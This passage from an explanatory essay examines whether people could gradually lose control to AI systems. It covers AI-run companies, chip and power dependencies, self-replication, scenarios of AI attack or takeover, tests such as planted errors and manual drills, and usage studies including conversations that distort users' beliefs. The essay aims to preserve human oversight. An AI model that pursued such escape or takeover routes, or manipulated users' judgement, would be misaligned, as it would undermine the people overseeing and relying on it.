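LoPucki also thought governments would find it nearly impossible to keep people in charge of companies. In most countries, an algorithm can lawfully have sole control of most kinds of company, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can easily move to another. American states compete for company registration fees, and they don't find out who controls the companies they create. Congress tried to fix part of this in 2021 by requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

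### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have declared that AI can't be a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022. Utah Code section *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any government body to recognise legal personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather. Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the state code's definition of "person" now excludes AI, software and any type of machine. The bill's sponsors had cited robots appointed as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

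Other attempts have gone less far. North Dakota considered a ban in 2023 but passed only a general definition of "person", as Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the tracker Legilist lists no action on it after 21 April (*HB 3546*, 2026).

Most of these laws don't restrict AI-run companies. Liebman notes that the Idaho and Utah laws deny personhood to animals, nature and AI but preserve it for corporations. An official in Utah therefore can't treat a program as a person, but can presumably still register a company whose rules require it to obey the program. The legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because the ban conflicts with the legal personhood of companies that AI operates.

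The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469* would go further and void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company. Any assets that an AI system managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The Ohio House of Representatives still listed the bill as in committee in April 2026.

Even this bill would have gaps. A human director could sign whatever the AI system proposed. The bill also counts any entity with legal personhood as a "person", so the responsible person could be another company. But the bill would make owners liable for harm and require them to supervise systems that could affect people's welfare. A farmer on the north road might then be able to sue the delivery agent's owner, if he could find out who that was.

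Liability is also the main motive behind these laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), since legislators don't want companies to blame their software for accidents. The article objects that none of the laws expires or requires a review as the science of AI consciousness develops. It suggests that Oklahoma could have made its bill lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it.

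### The case for giving AI some rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein recommend nearly the opposite in their 2024 paper "AI Rights for Human Safety". They consider AI systems that can act strategically and whose goals conflict with people's. If people can switch off such a system whenever they like, it has little to lose by attacking them, and people who expect an attack have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein propose giving these systems basic rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then profit from many small exchanges, and each side would lose that income if it attacked.

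Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 3 a year from peaceful trade. A side that launches a surprise attack gets 5 that year, but each side then gets only 1 a year in the conflict that follows. Attacking therefore gains 2 at once but loses 2 in every later year, so trade is better if, each year, the chance that the relationship will last another year is at least a half.

This changes if one side can win outright, because the winner faces no later years of conflict. AI systems also have no reason to trade if they no longer gain from it, so the proposal works best while they still need people. But rights to own property and make contracts would also let AI systems obtain money and legal standing without needing a person to cooperate. The proposal might make a sudden attack less likely while speeding up a gradual loss of control.

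### Computing and electricity

Most agents reach their model over the internet through a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can cancel their access within seconds. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and run. An agent that uses one of these models depends instead on whoever owns the machine it runs on, but it could move to another machine if it had a copy of the model and some money. The UK AI Security Institute has found in controlled tests that models are getting better at some of the skills they would need to copy themselves, but it cautions that success in these tests doesn't show they could do it in the real world.

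The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's consumption. A data centre that loses its connection to the grid can usually run on diesel generators for a day or two. Some AI companies have installed gas turbines next to their data centres, which can keep them running if a grid operator refuses to supply power, but they still depend on a pipeline company for gas. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel and could keep some machines running for years before anyone had to replace them.

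Cutting the power is probably the fastest way to stop an AI-run activity, but it also stops everything else in the building, which might include the servers that hold a hospital's records.

### Chips, buildings and repair

New chips depend on a long and narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Much of the pure quartz the industry needs comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene shut those mines in 2024, chip factories kept running on quartz they had in stock.

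Existing chips would also reduce the immediate effect of a refusal. If a data centre lost 10% of its chips each year and could buy no more, it would still have 59% of them after five years. Cotra expects that AI systems could at first run more copies of themselves by making their own code more efficient. If the software became twice as efficient in that time, the data centre could do 18% more work than at the start (0.59 × 2). Withholding chips would limit how far AI-run activities could grow, but it might take many years to stop an activity that already had enough chips.

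Knowledge may be as hard to replace as machinery. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asks Cotra how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if every employee disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it could take decades, because thousands of people know which settings a particular machine needs and never wrote them down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that more capable systems could work much of it out by trial and error.

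Software can work around a dead chip, but a technician still has to remove it from the rack. Meta reported that in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times, which may make repair look more automatic than it is.

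Robots could eventually do the technician's job. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most stay in one place and repeat a few movements. Lee thinks machines like these will do 95% to 99% of many jobs while a person brings them parts and repairs the machines. Replacing that person would take a robot that has good hands and rarely breaks down.

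Reliability matters because robots would also have to repair one another. Suppose each robot works for seven days before it fails, and another robot needs two days to fix it. The robots would spend about 29% of their working time on repairs. If each repair took eight days, they would break down faster than they could fix one another, and the number of working robots would fall until people stepped in.

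New data centres need land, permits and construction crews, which gives local residents an unusual amount of influence. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, estimated in 2025 that this opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects.

### When AI might manage alone

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are personal judgments by people who follow the subject closely, and nobody has mapped the whole supply chain well enough to check them.

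Part of their disagreement is about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that the main problem is poor software, in which case better AI could soon make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware isn't good enough either. He has seen delivery robots that worked well six years earlier spread much more slowly than he expected. He thinks going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable humanoid robots would take ten to twenty years.

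Cotra says companies make roughly 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year and no robot wore out, there would be about 10 million after ten years. Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size might need millions of bodies, which would fit within her ten years. If it needed 100 million, reaching that number would take between 13 and 14 years.

Cotra also allows for a different route, in which very capable AI systems invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Nobody has built such machines, so past growth in robot production is no guide to how soon they might appear.

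The number of people AI needs would fall steadily before it reached zero. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled workers might later be enough, wearing head cameras and taking instructions from an AI system through earpieces. Lee expected that to take far more people, since somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when a machine there jams. But he agreed that AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do all the work, if people put up with it, which he hoped they wouldn't.

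### The argument from leverage

Samuel Butler objected to his own thesis on the grounds that machines need people to feed and repair them. This is still one of the best reasons to doubt that people could lose control for good. AI-run activities need work that only people can do, and as long as this is true, people can stop them by refusing to do that work.

The argument is sound if everyone refuses together, but an activity needs only enough people to do its work. Suppose a data centre employs 20 technicians in a region where 5,000 people could do the job. If 99% of them refused on principle, the other 50 would be more than enough. The data centre could also offer higher wages. If it makes a profit of $30 million a year after paying its technicians $2 million, it could triple their pay and still make $26 million.

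Workers have more leverage when they are hard to replace. In 2018 protests by thousands of Google employees led Google to decide not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. But other companies took up the work, and the project continued.

People can refuse to help an AI-run activity only if they know they are helping one. A technician who replaces a faulty server does not know which customers' programs run on it. LoPucki warns that a company can hide that an algorithm controls it, so its suppliers, lawyers and hired workers might think they are dealing with an ordinary business.

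The people best able to cut off what AI agents need may also profit from supplying it. A cloud company earns money from the agents that rent its machines, and so do the power company and the landlord. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to push wages down, perhaps below what people need to survive, but leave most people much better off, partly because they also earn money from investments. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in automation. If they are right, people would have much less leverage as workers, and as investors they would lose income by refusing to supply the agents.

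Governments can act against the owners' interests, as they have with chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which it can do because so few companies make them. In 2025, however, it agreed to let Nvidia sell China a restricted chip in return for 15% of the revenue. A government that can restrict a critical input may therefore still choose to allow its sale in exchange for money.

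Critch and Tsimerman imagine a more extreme version in another fictional scenario. Robotics companies build fleets that can mine materials and make more robots, and their employees grow more loyal to the companies than to their countries. Anyone who objects resigns, so the employees who remain are unlikely to switch the robots off, even though they are the best placed to do it.

An AI-run activity can continue after the public withdraws its consent, even if it is far from self-sufficient, because it needs only enough willing suppliers. The number it needs falls as machines take over more of the work. Cotra thinks AI systems could hold power over the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. She warns that once they needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of volunteers or coerced workers might be enough.

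### Where people could refuse longest

An AI-run activity's need for legal standing is already a weak safeguard, because one cooperative person can lend that standing to a program. Its need for money is a stronger safeguard while people are the main customers, but this weakens as agents sell to one another and build up savings. Cloud companies and power companies can still stop an activity almost at once, though private power plants and models that anyone can download would make them less able to do so.

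AI-run activities would probably need people longest for making chips and doing skilled repairs. Technicians could stop most data centres within months if they all refused to work, but they would have to agree across many countries and turn down high wages. Cutting off the supply of chips would require only a handful of companies or governments, but it would work slowly. It would be most useful before the town's agents had all the computing they needed, although most residents would still see no reason to object then.

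## Tests that separate this path from ordinary automation

People have little reason to stop supplying an AI-run activity unless they can tell that they are losing control of it, and they can't tell this from the usual statistics. Suppose that after three years with its permit agent, the town hall issues twice as many permits with a third of the staff. These figures don't show whether software now runs the town or the town simply bought good software, because both paths involve rising AI use, fewer human steps and growing output.

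An observation supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. If output had a 95% chance of growing on either path, its growth should not change either councillor's opinion. Researchers haven't agreed on a better measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues named distinguishing helpful AI from the displacement of human influence as a research priority. Moon and Boudreaux wrote in April 2026 that no widely accepted metrics existed for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

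Good results can also hide a loss of control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) criticises measuring only whether an outcome is still possible, since other agents might be the ones making it possible. It prefers to measure empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's choice of action affects what happens later. To find out how much the council's choices matter, someone has to make a different choice and see what changes. Most of the useful tests therefore require people to interfere with the system.

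### What to expect on each path

| What people do or measure | If this is ordinary automation | If decisions are passing to AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Overrule an agent | The change holds | The agent's choice comes back, or people give in because overruling it costs too much |
| Plant clear errors in an agent's work | Reviewers catch most of them | Reviewers miss most of them |
| Change a goal | Services change to match | The written goal changes but services don't, or people no longer try |
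| Ask for a dropped service | It returns if enough people would pay or vote for it | It stays away even then |
| Run the activity by hand in a drill | Staff cope, though more slowly | Staff can't cope, or managers dare not hold the drill |
| Measure what AI-run firms buy for their own use | It stays a small share of output | Its share keeps growing |
| Let outsiders try to enter or audit | They can compete and make sense of the records | They can't get in, or can't follow what they find |

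Offices run entirely by people would fail some of these tests too. Officials ignore new goals, and bus companies drop routes that passengers want. So the town should also test offices that don't use agents, or test its own offices before they adopt agents. If the permit office ignored the council just as often in 2019, before it used agents, then the agents didn't cause the problem.

Purchases by AI-run firms are probably the least reliable sign, because an auditor would have to follow each purchase to its final use. Drills and changes of goal give clearer results, but they cost more and are somewhat disruptive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for AI companies that automate their own research, and stresses that no single one is enough. For example, AI's growing role in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if its work also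 contained more defects.

### RAND's warning signs

In the interview with RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how far the system's authority extends. He cares most about trends, because thousands of reasonable decisions to delegate can add up to no person really deciding anything. These measures are a good place to start because an office can track them without disturbing its work.

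The override rate is the hardest to interpret. It falls if reviewers stop paying attention, but also if the agent improves. It leaves out anything that never reaches a reviewer, such as a shopfront that a builder decided not to propose. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, similarly argues that appointing competent people isn't enough, because oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. The rate also counts an override the same whether it lasts or the agent reverses it a week later.

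A shortage of time is a better warning, since nobody can properly check a permit in ten seconds. But having enough time doesn't mean that reviewers use it well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faults were "silent", meaning the code still passed the automatic checks. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They had no time limit, so the people who missed faults weren't short of time. Some of the difference may be time spent fixing the faults.

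An organisation can track an agent's authority with what Chan and colleagues call a permission list, which records what AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. They consider this one of the easier metrics to collect. The list shows only formal authority, so it would not show the influence of an agent that may only make recommendations but always has them accepted. A narrow permission can also matter a great deal, as it did on the north road.

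Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. The audits would be more informative if they included some deliberate interference.

### Planting errors

Suppose reviewers reject 20 of every 1,000 proposals an agent makes and never reject a good one. If they are attentive and catch 80% of bad proposals, then 25 of the 1,000 were bad and 5 got through. If they are inattentive and catch only 20%, then 100 were bad and 80 got through. The approval rate is 98% in both cases, but the inattentive reviewers let through sixteen times as many bad proposals.

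Seeded errors, which are mistakes planted on purpose to see whether a reviewer catches them, can distinguish these cases. Say that a manager plants ten and the reviewers catch three. There are 120 ways to choose which three they catch, so the probability of this result is:

- for attentive reviewers, 120 × 0.8³ × 0.2⁷ ≈ 0.0008
- for inattentive reviewers, 120 × 0.2³ × 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.2013

Before rounding, the second number is exactly 256 times the first, so the result favours inattention by 256 to 1. The ratio can also be calculated directly from the seven misses and three catches as 4⁷/4³ = 4⁴ = 256, because each miss is four times as likely from an inattentive reviewer and each catch is four times as likely from an attentive one. If the manager had put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of attention beforehand, she should now put them at about 28 to 1 against it.

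The calculation depends on the assumed catch rates, and 80% may be too high even for careful people. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors. If attentive reviewers catch half of all errors instead of 80%, three catches favour inattention by less than 2 to 1. The manager should therefore give the same errors to some reviewers who have plenty of time and know to look for them, and use their catch rate as the standard.

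Asking reviewers how well they did is a poor substitute for testing them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent fault.

The planted errors also need to be clear, because missing an error that experts dispute is weak evidence that a reviewer wasn't paying attention. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators judged whether each of the same 50 clinical decisions contained an error. Their agreement scored 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

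Shared blind spots can reverse the result. Suppose seven of the ten errors break a new drainage rule, and there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody told the reviewers about it. Reviewers who don't know the rule will miss all seven, however careful they are. If they catch only the other three, the result favours attention by about 22 to 1. The office can fix this problem by teaching the rule. Planting several unrelated kinds of error would make such a result less likely.

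Catalini and colleagues warned that an AI checker can share blind spots with the agent it checks. *Beyond accuracy* likewise cautions that agreement among configurations from one model family is not independent evidence.

Reviewers who know about a test may try harder than usual. Suppose inattentive reviewers then catch 70% of errors, while attentive ones still catch 80%. Three catches would favour inattention by about 11 to 1 instead of 256 to 1. Eight catches would lose even more of their value as evidence, favouring attention by only about 1.3 to 1 instead of 4,096 to 1.

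Airports have a lot of experience with this problem. Many of them insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, and under European rules, screeners who miss too many must retrain. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the fake weapons. But screeners who rated a sample of the images said 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore have caught some of the fake weapons because they recognised the images as tests.

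Frequent tests can also improve the attention they are supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter that was usually absent. Adding extra displays that always contained the letter helped them find it in the ordinary displays. With two letters to find, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the extra displays. A permit office that planted only wrong measurements might therefore get better at spotting wrong measurements and still miss forged signatures. Its test scores would then exaggerate how well it catches other problems.

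### A lift, an airliner and a market

A lift passes nearly all these tests. Passengers can change their minds on the way, the building's owner can shut the lift down, inspectors can examine it, and most people can take the stairs. The door-close button is an exception. In many American lifts it reportedly does nothing for ordinary passengers, but the doors soon close anyway, so someone who pressed it would probably think it had worked. She would have to time the doors with and without pressing it to learn that she had no control over them.

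An airliner's autopilot, which the crew can disconnect, also looks like ordinary automation. Instructors already do something like planting errors when they make a simulated engine or instrument fail without warning. Manual flying is the weak point. As Dissanayake and colleagues recount, Lisanne Bainbridge warned long ago that automating routine work can leave people with too little experience to step in when the automation fails. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew lost control of the plane, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. A drill can therefore give false confidence if it leaves out the conditions in which people would have to take over.

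Algorithmic trading gives mixed results on these tests. During the crash of May 2010, nobody could have overruled the programs one trade at a time, and high-frequency traders briefly passed contracts back and forth among themselves. If programs traded like this all the time, the market would mainly serve itself. But this lasted only fourteen seconds, on an unusual afternoon. People could still trade by hand, though slowly, and regulators reconstructed what had happened and changed the rules.

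The gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the exchange's automatic five-second pause, according to the trade body FIA. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. People in this market had little control within any given second but a good deal over the following months. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage the programs can do before anyone responds.

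### A permit office run by agents

A larger city than the town might have agents that decide 40,000 permit applications a year, with twelve clerks reviewing a sample. Permits take two days and complaints have fallen. The council spends a year testing the office, with these invented results:

- Clerks overturn 50 refusals, and 48 of them stay overturned.
- The council tells the agents to stop favouring standard designs, and the share of unusual designs rises from 4% to 15% in six months.
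- Clerks catch three of ten planted errors, while reviewers with plenty of time catch eight.
- Clerks run one district by hand for a month and decide only 30 of its 250 applications.

The council still controls the goals, and the agents accept correction. But the clerks miss most errors and couldn't take over the work. If the agents began to make bad decisions, the council could correct them but might not find out it needed to.

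Having too few clerks could explain both of the last two results, so it would be a mistake to multiply their odds as if they were independent evidence. The council could find out by hiring and training more clerks, then repeating the tests a year later. If the scores recovered at a reasonable cost, this would be ordinary automation in an office that managers had understaffed. If the new clerks couldn't learn the job because nobody was left to teach them, or because nobody could understand the agents' records, the council would be much closer to losing control.

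These tests would still miss builders who asked an agent for advice and then never applied. An outside auditor could contact a random sample of them and ask what they had wanted to build.

### Could any result count against the hypothesis?

A critic might say that gradual disempowerment fits any evidence. Believers can call it relative disempowerment if people prosper and absolute disempowerment if people suffer. If people take back a decision, believers can say that the real loss hasn't happened yet.

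Some versions of the idea make no prediction that could fail, but this hypothesis implies that taking decisions back gets harder as organisations delegate more of them for longer. Researchers could run a manual drill at 100 offices in their first year with agents and 100 similar offices that have used agents for at least five years. If 10 of the newer users and 40 of the long-standing users failed, the result would support the hypothesis. If 10 and 11 failed, it would count against the hypothesis, especially if agents made most of the decisions in the second group. The researchers would have to choose the offices at random, since those that volunteer are probably the ones that expect to pass.

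Several other results would count against the hypothesis:

- Reviewers' catch rates hold steady while the volume of AI work grows.
- Overrides last, and services change when people change the goals.
- Dropped services return when enough people want them.
- Organisations that handed over most of their decisions take them back at a moderate cost.

Successful reversals would be the most persuasive evidence, because they would show people using the ability they are supposed to be losing. If most industries produced results like these for ten years while AI took on more work, it would be hard to keep believing that people were losing control. People could still say it might happen later, but they should consider it less likely than before.

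An industry could fail every test without meeting Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment.

### Would the warning come in time?

A more worrying objection is that people will fail the tests only once it is too late to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* raises this possibility for gradual disempowerment, because small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. It suggests looking for long-term trends.

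The objection is correct about lagging signs, such as overrides that stop working or a popular service that can't be brought back, because these appear after people have lost something. Leading signs appear earlier and include fewer trained staff, less time for each review, falling catch rates, drills that take longer each year, and growing lists of things agents may do without approval.

A leading sign is useful when it gives more warning time than the repair takes. The water utility that stopped training operators needed 40 of its original 100 to run the network by hand, so it would pass a pass-or-fail drill every year until year 6. If it counted its operators in year 2, it would find 72 and project a shortage in less than four years, which would leave enough time to train replacements.

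However, trends don't always continue smoothly. MIT describes an economic model in which relying on very accurate AI discourages people from learning, and shared knowledge has a critical threshold. In such a case, a straight-line projection could badly overestimate the time left. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the 2010 crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the market collapsed within minutes after years of automation. Chin acknowledges that people didn't lose their autonomy in the crash, but a regulator who waited for prices to fall would have had almost no time to prepare.

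Leading signs also produce false alarms. The number of lift operators fell for decades without putting anyone in danger. A falling count is therefore a better reason to hold a drill than to ban an agent. The utility could decide in advance to hold a full drill if it has fewer than 60 operators, and to start training more if the drill goes badly. At a loss of 15% a year, it would reach that point in just over three years, while it still had more than enough people to teach newcomers.

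## What has been measured so far

Most of the available data comes from AI companies' records of how customers and staff use their products, rather than from tests such as planted errors or manual drills. These records are better evidence of how people use AI agents than of how much authority the agents have. For example, a record can show that an agent worked for forty minutes without interruption, but not whose decision would have stood if a person had disagreed with it.

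### How far people let agents act alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and agents that other businesses build on its models. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. People who had used it fewer than 50 times used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times.

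Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. If so, they are less like the council clerk who stops reading applications and more like the grocer would be if she stopped signing every order but still stepped in when the lettuce order looked wrong.

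That reading is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked delegating may also have stopped using Claude Code long before their 750th session, so automatic approval could have risen partly because the users who remained were more willing to delegate. Anthropic adds that software is unusually well suited to supervision by watching for trouble, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works.

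An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user disagrees with the agent. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Only 5% of interruptions were to change what the user wanted. The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). Asking is a safeguard, but it gives the agent some control over which options are considered, since the user chooses from a list that the agent drew up.

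Most runs are short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic thinks users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. It believes models could handle more independence than people allow them, which suggests that people were still choosing to hold back.

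Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The decline in interventions is ambiguous in the same way as a falling override rate.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other businesses run. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, with a share of 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Claude classified the calls and sometimes wrongly labeled them as involving a person, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper limits. However, a business might review its agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

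Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring about individual mistakes but weak evidence that people could take the work back, because the grocer can cancel any one of her agent's orders and still be unable to run the shop without the agent.

Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, so the data cover programmers' use of agents much better than use by shops, banks or town halls. Some agents appeared to be trading cryptocurrencies with little human direction, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

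### Who decides what in a session

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to measuring real authority because it counts decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The study distinguishes planning decisions, about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished, from execution decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change.

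On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. On the four levels of decision, Claude mostly carried out tasks and chose the means, while people mostly still chose the goals, as we would expect from ordinary automation.

The average gives every decision the same weight, though. If Claude made three of a session's ten planning decisions, all three might be minor, or one might be when the work was good enough to stop. The study also doesn't test what happened when the user and Claude disagreed. A user who would have accepted any plan still counts as the decision-maker if the plan was hers.

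People who knew more about a task had Claude do more per prompt. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Experts also succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and everyone from intermediate level upwards in 28% to 33%. At least in these sessions, the people who delegated most were also the best able to judge the result. That is encouraging, but it will continue only if people keep acquiring expertise.

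A larger gap is that the study left out sessions in which nobody exchanged messages with the agent. Anthropic says such sessions are a substantial share of activity, and people presumably make the fewest decisions in them.

### Automation and collaboration

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into two broad kinds. In "automation", the user asks Claude to complete a task and gives little further input. In "augmentation", the user works with Claude, for example to refine a draft or learn about a subject.

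The balance between automation and augmentation has shifted back and forth. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which people delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%, and that automation had overtaken augmentation. By November 2025, Anthropic was reporting that augmentation had risen five percentage points to 52% and automation had fallen four to 45%. Augmentation reached 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Anyone extrapolating from the September report would have expected people to be delegating far more of their tasks by then.

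These figures are for the Claude chat service. Automation dominated Anthropic's business traffic in November 2025, as expected, because that traffic comes from other companies' programs. It had fallen sharply by February, which appears to contradict other trends. PPC Land attributes the apparent contradiction to a change in how workflows are classified, so the fall may not mean that people had returned to the work.

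Neither category is a very good measure of who made the decisions. If the grocer tells Claude to translate a label into French, that counts as automation, although she has decided everything that matters. If she spends an hour discussing her shop's future with Claude and adopts its plan, that counts as augmentation, even if Claude's preferences settled the outcome. The definition of automation in Anthropic's June 2026 edition even includes feedback loops, in which a user asks for an email and then keeps correcting it.

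The latest edition, from June, also rates how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Claude's chat service and in Cowork, its agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kind of task. When the task was to produce a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

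When Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so a more capable model doesn't fully explain the difference. The design of a product, or the habits of the people it attracts, also seems to affect how much people hand over to the AI. A company could change how much its customers decide by redesigning a screen, without improving the AI.

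Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, about 30% of whom worked in computing and mathematical jobs. Those who automated most were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects, and reported learning from AI at about the same rate as everyone else. Anthropic warns that people can lose skills while believing they are learning, so these answers don't settle whether using AI erodes skills, the question the studies of doctors tried to answer.

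Data on work also miss much of what people ask AI. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's work-focused filter would have removed 48% of the conversations in a wider collection. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies' analyses often address the companies' own questions, and in spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design studies using its data.

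### Handing over personal judgement

A study of work would leave out some conversations about relationships, beliefs and life decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in about 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service. The conversations came from one week in December 2025, according to The Decoder. One of the researchers, Raymond Douglas, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

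The researchers looked for conversations that risked leading users to believe something false, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study, gives the rates of severe cases. The last column applies those rates to the whole sample.

| What the conversation could distort | An invented example | Severe cases | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
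|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a man's false belief that his neighbours are spying on him | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements | Claude tells a woman what she should care about in a marriage, and she adopts its view | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions | Claude writes a message ending a friendship, and the user sends it against her own values | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Milder cases were much more common, and rates were higher for subjects such as relationships and lifestyle. These rates are low for a single conversation, but if a hypothetical service handled 10 million conversations a day, severe distortion of actions would occur in nearly 1,700 of them at the same rate.

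The study measured only the potential for a conversation to have these effects. The researchers couldn't follow up with users to see whether they changed their minds or regretted what they did. They also didn't compare these users with people who took their problems to a friend, a newspaper columnist or an astrologer. Some of those advisers presumably give domineering advice more often than once in 6,000 conversations.

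Still, the study bears on real authority more directly than most usage data, because it examines whose judgement a person ends up acting on. It also suggests that complaints would be a poor warning sign, since The Decoder reports that affected users initially rated these conversations positively. A person who has adopted Claude's view of her marriage will probably feel that she is making her own decision, which is the kind of influence that worried Mitelut and colleagues.

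### Inside AI companies

AI companies use their own agents early and heavily, so other workplaces may later resemble theirs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without people.

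Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4, or "leads", for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At that level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction.

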